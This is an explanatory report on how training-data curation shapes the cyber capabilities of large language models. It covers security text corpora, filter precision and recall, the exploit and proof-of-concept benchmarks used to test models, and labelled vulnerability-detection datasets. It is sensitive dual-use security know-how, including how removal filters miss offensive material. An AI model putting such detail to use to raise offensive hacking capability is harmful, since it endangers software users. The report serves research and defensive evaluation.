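# How data curation shapes the cyber capabilities of large language models

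## How security knowledge enters a language model's training data

A large language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text and code, to predict what comes next. In data curation, developers collect and clean this material, repeat the parts they value, generate more of what is scarce, and discard the rest. Their choices affect both attackers and defenders in software security, because a model that reads code well can help people repair flaws in the code or break into the machines that run it.

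Some developers add security material to training data on purpose, and others remove it. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, removed cyber-related data from the training of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the model scored 81.0% on an internal hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the removal. Nobody outside the company has verified these figures. The effect of such choices depends on how much a model's ability with software flaws comes from security data and how much from general coding skill. If it comes mostly from security data, developers can add or withhold it with little effect on the model's other skills. If it comes mostly from general coding skill, every strong coding model will be fairly good at hacking even when developers withhold the data.

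### Vulnerabilities, proofs of concept and exploits

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider make a program do something its developers did not intend. A publicly reported vulnerability usually receives a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which identifies its public record. The record contains a short description, the affected versions and often a code for the type of weakness from a separate catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration. The developers then publish a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw.

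A proof of concept (PoC) is an input that triggers a vulnerability, such as a malformed image that crashes a picture viewer. An exploit uses the flaw to take control of the target, for example by making the viewer run the attacker's code. Turning a crash into an exploit can take a lot of work, and people who report flaws often stop at the crash because it is enough to convince developers that the problem is real.

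Each vulnerability is documented in the vendor's advisory, the patch and its commit message, and sometimes a researcher's blog post explaining how the flaw was found. Contestants in capture-the-flag competitions (CTFs), who break into deliberately weak programs to retrieve a hidden string, also often publish their solutions. Most of this is dual-use data, meaning that it helps both attackers and defenders. For example, attackers can study the patch that administrators install to fix a flaw and learn where unpatched copies are weak.

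### What a model meets at each stage of training

Language models are trained in stages, and security material takes a different form in each. Few developers describe their training fully. The Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi does, and its paper *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) documents six models from the first training data to the final weights.

Pretraining is the first stage and by far the largest. The biggest K2-Horizon model learned to predict the next token (a word or part of one) over 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text. Web text already includes security material, so nobody needs to add it deliberately. For *RedSage*, Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise cybersecurity pages and ran it over FineWeb, a public collection of about 15 trillion tokens crawled between 2013 and 2024.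 The classifier identified about 125 million documents containing 89.8 billion tokens, or about 0.6% of the collection.

The figure of 125 million documents is approximate. It will include some documents by mistake, and it omits others because FineWeb's developers had already discarded pages that did not look enough like English before the classifier ran. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2025) found that FineWeb's cut-off would throw out CVE descriptions, which are full of code, abbreviations and broken sentences. A developer can therefore remove security material unintentionally through routine filtering.

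Source code also carries security knowledge, since public repositories hold flawed code, repaired code and the messages that explain the repair. Developers sometimes change the share of code in the training data for reasons unrelated to security. For example, midway through pretraining, the K2 Team raised the share of web text and moved weight from source code to worked examples of reasoning about code.

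Mid-training continues the same text prediction on less data of higher quality. For the large K2-Horizon model, it covered about 1.9 trillion tokens, with more long documents, reasoning and code. It also included trajectories, which record the steps a model takes while working on a task with tools. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller version of the same plan at the Allen Institute for AI, with up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining followed by 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge. FineWeb's 89.8 billion security tokens are nearly as many as Olmo 3 used in mid-training.

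A model's ability can change greatly over a relatively small amount of late training data. The K2-Horizon flagship scored 70.7 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, after the first of its four mid-training stages and 84.9 after the last, although the first stage had used most of the token budget. The later stages also lengthened the text the model could take in at once, so the gain cannot be attributed to the data alone. Security material can enter the data at this point without being planned. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, this happened with vulnerability-research tasks in Moonshot's mid-training corpora. Resuming a finished model's training in text prediction on a specialised corpus is usually called continued pretraining. Suryanto and colleagues and Kassianik and colleagues both built their security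 models this way.

Post-training covers all training after text prediction. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good answers or work. Suryanto and colleagues used other language models to turn 28,637 curated documents, including attack frameworks, penetration-testing write-ups and tool manuals, into about 266,000 conversations between an expert and an assistant. The examples can also be trajectories. In *CyberFactory*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on records of a teacher model inspecting code, running tools and revising its attempts to trigger real vulnerabilities.

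In reinforcement learning, the model learns by attempting tasks in an environment rather than from examples. An automatic verifier scores each outcome, and training favours whatever succeeded. A security environment might contain a vulnerable program and a check on whether the model's input crashes it, or a broken program and a check on whether the model's patch fixes it. Developers order the training steps differently. The K2 Team ran reinforcement learning first for its flagship and fine-tuned afterwards, whereas the Olmo team fine-tuned first, then trained on pairs of better and worse answers, and finished with reinforcement learning.

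*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts post-training for Olmo 3 at 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the total. But token counts are a poor guide to what reinforcement learning contributes, because the model produces the attempts itself and the developer supplies only tasks and checks. A few thousand vulnerable programs, which would be a negligible share of a pretraining corpus, could provide enough tasks for a long period of reinforcement learning.

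### Knowing, finding, exploiting, defending

A model's "cyber capability" includes at least three abilities, which data may affect differently.

A model can learn facts about vulnerabilities and tools directly from text, such as what a given CVE concerns, which weakness type it belongs to, or what a scanning tool's options do. Finding a vulnerability requires reading unfamiliar code and working out where it fails, which draws on general programming skill at least as much as on security reading. Building an exploit requires a long chain of steps, each dependent on the one before, and usually many failed attempts, but very little public writing records those failures.

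A model can make progress towards an exploit without completing it, and a single percentage score can hide this. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a British and an American government testing body tested Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, on ExploitBench. This Carnegie Mellon University test is built around flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of the 24% scored by GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. But it got its own code to run on none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so on 20 on average.

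Defensive work, a further group of abilities, covers writing patches, writing secure code and analysing threats. It partly overlaps with attack. Someone who repairs a flaw must understand how an input reaches it, but must also keep the rest of the program working, which an attacker can ignore. *CyberForge* (2026) offers some evidence that training carries over to other programming languages. It injected weaknesses into real C and C++ projects, collected trajectories on the modified projects and trained models on those trajectories. Scores rose by between 3.3 and 14.7 points on SEC-bench, a security test, and also rose on PatchEval, whose tasks are entirely in Go, JavaScript and Python. Memorised facts about C programs would not help much there, so the models had probably learned something closer to a general method.

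### Two kinds of test

A question-and-answer test compares a model's replies with stored answers. Many of these tests are multiple choice because, as Kassianik and colleagues point out, a model fresh from pretraining often fails to follow instructions, which makes free-form answers hard to score. Their set of tests includes a harder task, in which the model reads a CVE description and names the underlying weakness type. On that task, their security-trained model with 8 billion parameters matched a general model with 70 billion. The result is useful to an analyst who sorts vulnerability reports, but the task doesn't test whether the model could find a flaw in a browser, and Kassianik and colleagues state that they did not design the model for coding.

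An executable test gives the model a working environment and checks what happens. CyberGym, which Yang and colleagues use, contains 1,507 real vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. The model receives a description and the code, and must produce a PoC. Writing *b⁻* for the program before the patch, *b⁺* for the program after it and *x* for the model's input, the rule for success is:

CRASH(*b⁻*, *x*) and not CRASH(*b⁺*, *x*)

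The second half of the rule excludes inputs that crash the program for an unrelated reason. Guessing almost never succeeds, whereas a model that guesses on four-option questions will get about a quarter of them right.

A model can do well on security questions and badly on security tasks. Even one trained on every advisory may lose track of a large codebase or run out of time. The reverse can also happen, because a model that programs well but cannot recall weakness catalogues can still read the code, try an input, look at the crash report and try again.

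Scores on executable tests depend partly on the software around the model. Yang and colleagues ran their trained model on CyberGym with different ways of handling a long working history. The same model solved 45.6% of tasks when the software cut off old material and 58.1% when it condensed the history into a summary. CyberGym also supplies a description of the flaw, which a person hunting for unknown vulnerabilities would not have. It requires only a PoC, so a high score is not evidence that a model can build exploits.

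### How a filter works

A filter is a rule or classifier that decides which documents or tasks stay in the training data. The crudest kind is a keyword list. Kassianik and colleagues began with about 800 security terms and counted a document as relevant if it contained any of them. This took little compute and missed few relevant documents, but it let in many pages unrelated to security.

They therefore trained a small classifier on 26,000 documents that another language model had labelled, half as about security and half as not. Such a classifier scores each document, and the developer picks a threshold above which a document counts as security material. Lowering the threshold catches more security documents but also lets in more unrelated ones.

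A filter's recall is the share of target documents that it catches. Its precision is the share of caught documents that are targets. Suppose a developer wants to remove 5,000 offensive security documents from a corpus of 1,000,000, using a filter that has a recall of 95% and wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents.

| | Offensive | Harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Removed | 4,750 | 9,950 | 14,700 |
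| Kept | 250 | 985,050 | 985,300 |

Of the 14,700 deleted documents, 4,750 are offensive, so precision is about 32%. The other two-thirds are harmless. The classifier wrongly deletes only 1% of harmless documents, but these outnumber offensive ones by 199 to 1. It also leaves 250 offensive documents in the data.

This makes published accuracy figures easy to misread. Kassianik and colleagues' classifier reached an F1 score (a kind of average of precision and recall) of 0.924 on held-out documents, and the labelled collection was split evenly between the two classes. The imaginary classifier in the table would have a precision of 99% and an F1 of 0.97 on an even split, but its F1 is only 0.48 on the million-document corpus, because target documents are much rarer there.

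Raising the threshold might cut recall to 80% and the false-alarm rate to 0.1%. The filter would then delete 995 harmless documents but leave 1,000 offensive ones. The better setting depends on the purpose. A team adding security knowledge can miss some pages and mainly needs the ones it keeps to be good, while a team removing dangerous material worries about what stays. The false alarms also tend to be the harmless documents that most resemble an attack guide, such as patch notes and defensive tutorials, so a removal filter harms defenders more than deleting the same number of harmless documents at random would.

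Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, usually accompanies filtering. Suryanto and colleagues compared compact fingerprints of whole documents to catch near-copies, and Kassianik and colleagues looked for repeated paragraphs. Copies make it harder to filter out specific content. A popular write-up may appear on dozens of sites in slightly different forms, each scored separately, and the content stays in the training data if even one copy scores below the removal threshold.

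### Security data or general skill

Early evidence is mixed on whether cyber capability comes from security data or from general skill. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5, a general model, on security trajectories, and the share of CyberGym tasks it solved with an hour for each rose from 29.6% to 58.1%. The model's size and design stayed the same, so the training made the difference. But Kimi K2.7, a general-purpose model without that training, reached 51.7% in the same setting. General skill may be enough to achieve most of the higher score, or Kimi K2.7 may have already absorbed plenty of security material, and we can't tell which from its score. It is also unclear how much of the gain over Qwen 3.5 came from security knowledge, since the trajectories also taught the model to work patiently with tools, which is useful for any programming task.

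Kimi K3 came close to the leading American models on popular benchmarks but lagged far behind them in cyber and mathematics, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). The cyber gap alone might suggest that general skill is not enough and that the model lacked security data, but a weakness in long, exact reasoning would explain both shortfalls. A separate article, The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, suggests distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, as a possible cause, which is a reasonable guess.

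Comparing two models that differ only in whether they were trained on certain data gives much better evidence. Ettinger and colleagues needed about 56 days on 1,024 specialised processors to train Olmo 3 Think 32B, a mid-sized model, and they put the cost at $2.75 million. Post-training took only about nine of those days, so a comparison at the pretraining stage means paying for most of the process twice. Researchers without a large budget can afford either to compare small models trained from scratch or to vary only the late stages of a larger model's training, after it has already trained on the web's material about hacking.

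## Security text corpora: Primus, Foundation-Sec-8B and RedSage

Three teams have run the less compute-intensive kind of experiment, which changes only the late training data. Each took an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, continued its pretraining on security text and compared the result with the original model. In *PRIMUS*, Yu, Chiang and colleagues (2025) at the security company Trend Micro built a set of security corpora and trained Meta's Llama 3.1 on them. Kassianik and colleagues at Cisco built Foundation-Sec-8B, also from Llama 3.1, and Suryanto and colleagues built RedSage from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. RedSage's entire training took about 4,100 processor-hours, roughly 0.3% of what Olmo 3 Think 32B took.

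### Choosing documents by hand

Yu and colleagues and Suryanto and colleagues both began with a "seed", a small collection of documents from sources they trusted.

The Primus seed holds 674,848 documents and 191 million tokens. Just over half of the tokens come from 559,054 short descriptions of vulnerabilities, and another third from the websites of security companies, including product pages and FAQs. The rest includes news, books, Wikipedia articles and ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods kept by the non-profit MITRE. Trend Micro's analysts added notes on malware and hacking groups, gathered partly from underground forums and honeypots (decoy machines that attract attackers). Wikipedia has no security section, so the team started from its "Computer Security" category, asked GPT-4o which subcategories belonged, and kept 375. Where a page was useful but badly formatted, they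 had a language model rewrite it as a blog post, a textbook passage or a set of questions and answers.

RedSage's seed is smaller, at 28,637 documents and 150 million tokens, but its documents are much longer. About half of the text consists of manuals and cheat sheets for command-line programs. A quarter is offensive security material, including hacking tutorials and 596 solutions to capture-the-flag challenges. The rest is mostly Wikipedia articles and reference catalogues such as ATT&CK and the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). Suryanto and colleagues added a second, less carefully sorted collection of 459,473 documents and 700 million tokens. It contains programming tutorials, internet standards, 194,134 records from the US National Vulnerability Database and about 80,000 pages from the Primus seed.

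### Searching the web for more

A seed covers only a small part of what people have written about security, so both teams used a classifier to look for more security text in FineWeb.

Yu and colleagues trained their classifier to distinguish seed documents from random FineWeb pages, using ten random pages for each seed document. They then used it to score every FineWeb page from 0 to 1. To choose a threshold, they sampled 50 pages from each band of scores and used GPT-4o to check whether each page was about security. In the higher bands, more than 60% of the pages were about security. Below 0.003, the share fell to under half, so they set the threshold there.

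This gave Yu and colleagues 20.3 million pages, containing 15.3 billion tokens. A threshold of 0.9 would have kept only 1.2 billion tokens, so more than nine-tenths of the selected text scored lower than that. A sizeable minority of the pages probably had little to do with security. Yu and colleagues wanted most of the pages to be about security, but they also noted that some general text helps a model keep what it already knows.

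Many of the pages were copies. FineWeb's developers removed duplicates within each crawl of the web but not between crawls, so a page that stayed online for years can appear many times. Removing the copies left 3.4 million pages and 2.57 billion tokens, about a sixth of the original text. Yu and colleagues tested whether this helped by training one model on 0.23 billion tokens from the deduplicated pages and another on the same number of tokens from the pages before deduplication. The first model did clearly better on multiple-choice security questions.

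Suryanto and colleagues trained their classifier on posts and papers that people had already tagged by topic on sites such as Reddit and Stack Exchange. Before further processing, it selected almost six times as many tokens as the Primus classifier. Estimates of how much security text the web contains therefore depend heavily on the classifier and its threshold.

| Stage of the RedSage web corpus | Documents | Tokens |
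|---|---:|---:|
| FineWeb, crawls from 2013 to 2024 | 24.5 billion | 17.2 trillion |
| Pages classified as security | 125 million | 89.8 billion |
| General text added, duplicates removed | 52 million | 46.8 billion |
| Newest 5 of 20 parts, used in training | 13 million | 11.7 billion |

(The 17.2 trillion comes from the paper's appendix; its main text gives about 15 trillion.)

The team divided the security pages into 20 parts by date and added general educational pages equal to 30% of each part's size. This technique, called replay, guards against catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model learned earlier. They then removed near-duplicates across the whole mixture. The paper reports that the number of documents fell by 58%, but that figure compares the final mixture with the security pages alone, so deduplication must have removed more than 58% of the mixture.

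The last step cut the corpus from 52 million documents to 13 million to limit cost, not to improve quality. The team trained on only the newest five parts, leaving three-quarters of the prepared corpus unused. The 11.7 billion tokens it used also include some general text, which would make up a little under a quarter of them if deduplication removed the same share of security and general pages.

### What ordinary quality filters throw away

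Primus and RedSage searched FineWeb for security text, so they could find only pages that FineWeb's developers had kept. Kassianik and colleagues thought FineWeb was a poor starting point. It drops any page that a language-identification program scores below 0.65 for English. Their example of a lost page is the public record of a 2016 flaw in MediaWiki, the software that runs Wikipedia. The record scores below 0.65, though a security analyst would find it usable. It has one full sentence describing the flaw, surrounded by dates, version numbers, package names and links.

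Other common rules have similar effects. The filters behind C4, an older web corpus, delete lines that don't end in punctuation and discard any document containing a curly bracket, which is common in C, Java and JavaScript code. Yu and colleagues applied most of C4's rules to their seed but switched these two off. They also removed text to which a small model trained on Wikipedia assigned too low a probability, using a cutoff they set by hand for each source. Kassianik and colleagues had a large language model label 1,000 random documents from their collection for quality and relevance, then tested a range of filters on them. Some filters rejected pages from the CVE and ATT&CK databases, so the team dropped most of the rule-based ones.

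Filtering can also remove parts of a document. Threat reports are full of web addresses, IP addresses and hashes (long strings of characters that identify a file), and developers often replace these with a label or delete them as noise. *Ignore Me But Don't Replace Me* (Jang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) found 16,272 web addresses per million words in technical threat reports, compared with 404 in C4 and 62 in Wikipedia. The reports also contained 1,225 CVE numbers per million words, compared with 3 in C4 and fewer than 1 in Wikipedia.

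They then tested six ways of handling these strings while training RoBERTa, a small model that learns by filling in hidden words. Replacing every string with a label raised the model's score from 0.648 with ordinary training to 0.664 when they later fine-tuned it to pick out names of malware, systems and organisations in reports. But its accuracy at restoring hidden security terms near hashes, IP addresses or CVE numbers fell from 46.0% to 43.8%. The method they preferred left the strings in place, never trained the model to predict the random ones, and trained it to recognise each string's type. It scored 0.667 and 46.4% on the two tests. These differences are small, and models like Llama train differently, by predicting each token in turn. Still, the experiment gives some evidence that the strings carry information that deletion would lose.

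Cisco collected its own data for Foundation-Sec-8B. Its crawler started from a list of security sites and followed links only from pages that passed a relevance filter. The team wrote separate scrapers for valuable sites that a general crawler handles badly. Together, the crawler and scrapers gathered more than 4 tebibytes of raw material, which yielded just under 25 gibibytes of clean text, or about 0.6%. Much of the loss was harmless, since web pages consist largely of layout code, but the pipeline also discarded about 90% of the files. The final corpus had 5.1 billion tokens, including good documents on attackers' methods that the team repeated so that the model would see them more often.

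It is unclear whether the separate crawl was worth the effort, because Kassianik and colleagues did not train a second model on FineWeb text for comparison. Developers who use FineWeb can also replace some of the missing text from other sources, as Primus and RedSage both do with large collections of vulnerability records. Code-heavy pages on small personal sites would be harder to recover because nobody keeps a list of them.

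### Turning documents into conversations

Suryanto and colleagues used a method they call agentic augmentation to turn their seed data into conversations for fine-tuning. Llama 3.3 70B selected the kinds of conversation that would suit each document, whereas earlier work had used a fixed list of templates.

The process starts by splitting the seed into pieces of up to 32,768 tokens. Llama, acting as a "planner", reads a piece and lists the skills someone could learn from it, with several types of exercise for each skill. An "augmenter" then turns each plan into a multi-turn conversation between a user and an expert, based on the original text. A final check removes conversations that are badly formatted, inconsistent or off-topic.

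The paper illustrates this with the manual of a tool that lists the devices on a local network. The planner proposed four skills: discovering devices, writing commands, reading the output, and fixing configuration problems. For device discovery, the augmenter wrote a conversation in which a user asks how to find the machines on their own network, then about the options, and then how the tool identifies a device's manufacturer.

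The conversations average 9.7 turns and total 353 million tokens, more than twice the length of the seed. About 41% concern command-line tools and 15% offensive skills. The method makes dry reference material much easier to learn from, but it works less well for long accounts of practical work. Capture-the-flag solutions in the seed average 18,472 tokens, while the conversations based on them average 1,323. Each conversation can therefore cover only part of the work, and it explains that part afterwards. A trajectory of the kind used in CyberFactory would instead record the attempts themselves.

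Nobody has shown how much the conversations helped. Suryanto and colleagues fine-tuned RedSage on a mix of the conversations and general instruction data, then trained it further on general examples of better and worse answers. They did not report results for a version fine-tuned without the conversations. The finished model beat Qwen's own assistant version by an average of more than five points across nine security tests, but the two models differ in all of their post-training data.

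### What the models gained

The evidence on continued pretraining is better because each team tested the model before and after it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three tests that all three teams used. The teams asked the questions somewhat differently, so the change within a cell is more informative than a comparison between columns.

| Test | Primus | Foundation-Sec-8B | RedSage |
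|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Naming the weakness type behind a CVE (CTI-Bench) | 59.1 → 67.8 | 63.0 → 72.0 | 63.5 → 78.4 |
| Questions on threat intelligence (CTI-Bench) | 64.2 → 66.8 | 62.3 → 66.2 | 68.8 → 71.0 |
| Questions on general security (CyberMetric) | 85.6 → 86.6 | 84.8 → 84.8 | 92.0 → 92.6 |

All three models improved most at naming the weakness type, a task with more than 900 possible answers in the CWE catalogue. They gained zero to four points on the two sets of multiple-choice questions.

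The averages hide how uneven the gains were. RedSage's mean over nine tests rose from 80.8% to 84.6%, and about four-fifths of the rise came from two of them, weakness naming and a quiz on known vulnerabilities. Yu and colleagues report an improvement of 15.88% for Primus, which sounds larger than it is. Their total adds up six scores and subtracts the model's average error in predicting how severe a vulnerability is. That error fell from 1.27 to 1.09, which accounts for about half of the improvement. The six scores rose by about three points on average.

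Suryanto and colleagues also retested Foundation-Sec-8B against Llama 3.1, and their results support Cisco's. Foundation-Sec-8B scored 9.6 points higher than Llama at naming weaknesses, but only 1.5 points higher on average across nine tests. On SecBench, another set of multiple-choice questions, it scored slightly lower than Llama in both teams' tests.

The models could have memorised the answers, because public vulnerability records often state the weakness type and the training corpora contain many of these records. Suryanto and colleagues removed overlaps between their own benchmark and their synthetic conversations, but that would not catch a CTI-Bench question whose answer appears in a public database. Two results make memorisation a less likely explanation. The full RedSage model, whose training included the National Vulnerability Database, scored 78.4% on weakness naming, no better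 than the 78.6% of a version that the paper describes as trained on the seed alone. The Primus seed, more than half of which is vulnerability descriptions, raised the score by only two points. RedSage's seed contains the CWE catalogue, so its models probably learned the list of possible answers and what each one means.

### Which text produced the gain

The Primus and RedSage teams each tested their curated seed and their web text separately, and they got opposite results on which helped more. For Primus, the seed alone improved the total score by 2.1% and the web text alone by 11.5%. For RedSage, the seed alone raised the nine-test average by 3.6 points and the web text alone by 1.9. Combining the two raised RedSage's average by only 0.1 points more than the seed alone did.

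The contents of the seeds explain this better than the amount of text does. Primus had 13 times as many tokens of web text as of seed text, which might have favoured the web text, but RedSage had 78 times as many and the seed still did better. A third of the Primus seed came from company websites, which cover products more than how attacks work, whereas RedSage's seed consisted largely of catalogues, manuals and tutorials. The benchmarks draw on the same kinds of source, most clearly for weakness naming. A fairly small amount of text can raise a score a lot if it covers what the benchmark tests.

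Yu and colleagues also tested whether training on examples of reasoning helps. They had OpenAI's o1-preview model solve CTI-Bench problems step by step, kept about 2,400 correct solutions and fine-tuned Llama on them. They then tested it on questions from study materials for CISSP, a professional security certificate. Llama scored 72.9% when it could reason before answering. Fine-tuning on the solutions raised this to 75.8%, the earlier security training raised it to 76.0%, and the two together raised it to 77.8%. The 10% gain in the paper's abstract is measured from a baseline of 70.7%, Llama's score when it had to answer immediately, so part of the gain comes from letting the model reason first, which requires no security data.

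The choice of starting model mattered more than any of these corpora. In Suryanto and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B averaged 80.8% without extra security training, while Foundation-Sec-8B averaged 76.9% after training on 5.1 billion tokens of security text. Before any such training, Qwen led Llama by 5.4 points, which was more than either team gained from its security text. This suggests that broad pretraining supplies most of the knowledge these tests measure. However, Qwen3-8B's 36 trillion training tokens may include far more security material than the specialised corpora, so the result doesn't show that security text is unimportant. Weakness naming was again the exception, with Foundation-Sec-8B scoring 75.4% and Qwen3-8B 63.5%.

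### What the models lost

Each model lost a little general ability. Foundation-Sec-8B fell from 61.7% to 59.3% on MMLU, a broad test covering 57 academic and professional subjects, and Suryanto and colleagues found a similar drop when they repeated the test. RedSage lost 0.9 points on MMLU and an average of 1.6 points over six general tests. RedSage was trained with replay data and Foundation-Sec-8B apparently was not, which may be why RedSage lost less on MMLU, but the models differ in too many ways to be sure.

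Primus lost some of its ability to hold a conversation. After security training and a short round of instruction tuning, it scored 7.91 on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades a model's answers from 1 to 10. The original Llama scored 8.35. Yu and colleagues recovered most of the loss by merging the parameters of the two models. A blend of 75% Primus and 25% original Llama scored 8.29 and kept nearly all of the security gains.

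Suryanto and colleagues claim that their method also improves general reasoning, since the finished RedSage beat every other 8-billion-parameter model they tested on general benchmarks. But that model had also been trained on a large amount of general instruction data. The comparison is cleaner after continued pretraining alone, and at that stage the model's general scores had gone down.

### What multiple choice leaves out

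Almost all of these results come from multiple-choice questions with four options. In Suryanto and colleagues' version, the software takes whichever of the letters A to D the model gives the highest probability as its answer, so the model doesn't write a reply. This method takes little compute, is easy to repeat, and gives a reasonable idea of whether a model recognises a correct statement about security.

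The scores depend a good deal on how the test is run. SecEval is a set of security questions that GPT-4 wrote from textbooks and official documents. Kassianik and colleagues left it out because most models did well on it, and they reported a score of 86% for Llama 3.1 8B. Suryanto and colleagues measured 54% for the same model. The two groups may have selected different questions and scored them differently, but the 32-point gap is several times larger than any average gain from security training.

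RedSage's own benchmark has further problems. Suryanto and colleagues used language models to write its 30,000 multiple-choice questions from the same seed documents that went into training. Even so, continued pretraining raised the score by about one point at most, from 84.2% to 85.2%, so Qwen had probably already learned most of this public material. The benchmark also has 240 open questions, which Llama 3.3 70B marks. The same model wrote RedSage's training conversations, so it may give higher marks to answers that resemble its own. In one example, Llama marked a detailed answer about a command as wrong because one option differed from the reference answer. It only compared the texts, and nobody ran the command to check whether it worked.

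These tests are also weak evidence of whether a model can do practical security work. RedSage's fine-tuned version named the right weakness type 76.7% of the time, compared with 74.2% for GPT-5, and it trailed GPT-5 by only about five points on average over the nine tests. But none of the nine requires a model to search through unfamiliar code, so the scores don't show that a model small enough for a home computer is nearly as good as GPT-5 at finding flaws in software.

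Kassianik and colleagues excluded CyberSecEval 3, which includes autonomous offensive operations, because they wanted to measure knowledge. Suryanto and colleagues left interactive capture-the-flag tests out of their comparison of benchmarks for similar reasons. Excluding these more practical tests is fair for teams building assistants for security analysts, but it leaves open whether training on more security text makes a model any better at attacking or repairing a program.

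The closest thing to practical evidence comes from Cisco and concerns defence. Kassianik and colleagues fine-tuned Foundation-Sec-8B to identify ATT&CK techniques in written threat reports, which analysts do every day. In internal tests, it beat a similarly sized Llama model by more than 10%. But the task is still to match a description to a catalogue entry, much like naming weaknesses, the task on which all three models improved most.

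## Labelled code: vulnerability datasets and secure-coding data

Security text teaches a model what kinds of weakness exist. To teach models to find weaknesses in a program, researchers have mostly used labelled code, which is a large collection of functions (named blocks of code that each do one job) marked as vulnerable or not. Fine-tuning a model on this collection produces a detector that classifies new functions the same way. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) surveyed 81 papers on machine learning for vulnerability detection and found that 88% defined the task this way.

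### From patches to labels

Labelling hundreds of thousands of functions by hand would take far too long, so most teams derive the labels from patches. Developers record each change to a program as a commit, which preserves the code before and after. Teams usually collect commits that fixed known vulnerabilities and label the old version of every changed function as vulnerable. They label the new versions, and the functions that the commit didn't change, as safe.

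Big-Vul, published in 2020, is one of the most popular datasets in the field and contains C and C++ code from commits found through CVE records. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2023) built *DiverseVul* by searching websites where developers discuss security problems. They gathered 7,514 commits from 797 projects, which yielded 18,945 functions labelled vulnerable and 330,492 labelled safe.

The shortcut mislabels functions because a commit often does more than repair the flaw. Suppose a developer adds a missing length check to one function. The check can return an error, so the developer changes three other functions to handle it. The same commit also tidies the spacing in a fifth. The shortcut labels all five as vulnerable, but only one was. Some vulnerabilities also arise from the way several functions work together, so the label does not fit any single function.

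Chen and colleagues manually checked 50 randomly chosen "vulnerable" functions from DiverseVul and found that 60% were labelled correctly. In 10%, the flaw was spread over several functions; in 12%, the developers had changed a harmless function to fit the repair; and in 18%, the change was unrelated to the flaw. In Big-Vul, only 25% of the labels were correct, and half of the functions were unrelated to any vulnerability. Many of its commits from Chromium and Android did not fix security flaws. The Big-Vul percentages are consistent with a sample of only 32 functions, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 42%, which would still leave most labels wrong.

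Human review doesn't necessarily make labels accurate. Three security researchers spent about 600 hours reviewing commits for a dataset called Devign, and Chen and colleagues described its labels as high quality. A year later, *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024), which shares three authors with the DiverseVul paper, reported that only 24% of a sample of Devign's labels were correct. Devign's reviewers had judged whole commits, often wrongly, and then labelled every changed function. For another dataset, SVEN, the builders checked functions one by one. Their labels were 94% accurate but covered only 1,606 functions and nine types of weakness.

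### How PrimeVul changed the data

Ding and colleagues built the PrimeVul dataset by merging Big-Vul, DiverseVul, CrossVul and CVEfixes and relabelling the functions under two stricter rules. Under the first rule, a function counts as vulnerable if it is the only one that a security commit changed. Under the second, it counts if the description in the US National Vulnerability Database names the function, or if the description names its file and the commit changed no other function in that file. The team dropped every commit in which no function met either rule.

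| Dataset | Labelling | Correct "vulnerable" labels | Vulnerable test functions with a copy in training |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Big-Vul | Automatic | 25% | 12.7% |
| CrossVul | Automatic | 47.8% | not measured |
| CVEfixes | Automatic | 51.7% | 18.9% |
| DiverseVul | Automatic | 60% | 3.3% |
| Devign | By hand, per commit | 24% | 0.6% |
| PrimeVul | Automatic, stricter rules | 86% and 92% | 0% |

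(The two PrimeVul figures are for the first and second rule.)

The stricter rules exclude a lot of data. PrimeVul has 228,800 safe functions and 6,968 vulnerable ones, little more than a third of the number labelled vulnerable in DiverseVul alone. The rules also favour repairs confined to one function, so flaws that involve several functions are probably scarcer in PrimeVul than in real software. CyberFactory instead runs the program to see whether the flaw can be triggered, which avoids relying on such rules but takes more work for each example.

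The last column of the table concerns duplicates. A model that has trained on a function can recognise a copy of it in the test set without detecting any vulnerability. DiverseVul excluded exact duplicates but missed copies that differed only in spacing. Ding and colleagues removed spaces, tabs and line breaks before comparing functions. They had also found identical functions with opposite labels in Big-Vul.

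PrimeVul also splits its functions by date, with the oldest 80% for training, the next 10% for tuning and the newest 10% for testing. Functions from the same commit always go in the same set. Earlier teams had usually split their data at random, so a model could train on the repaired version of a function and then be tested on the older, flawed version. Developers also often fix the same mistake in several places with one commit, and a random split would put some of those near-identical repairs in training and others in the test.

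Finally, the team matched 5,480 vulnerable functions with their repaired versions. The functions in each pair share at least 80% of their text and often differ only by an added check or a corrected buffer size. A model gets credit for a pair only if it labels the vulnerable function as vulnerable and the repaired one as safe, so it can't succeed by learning that a certain project or style of code tends to have flaws.

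### The fall in scores

Most papers on vulnerability detection report an F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*, here counted over flagged functions instead of filtered documents:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it stays close to the lower of the two. The best detector in the DiverseVul experiments had a precision of 51.8% and a recall of 43.3%, giving an F1 of 47.2%. It wrongly flagged about 3.5% of safe functions, which would mean about 700 false alarms in a project with 20,000 safe functions.

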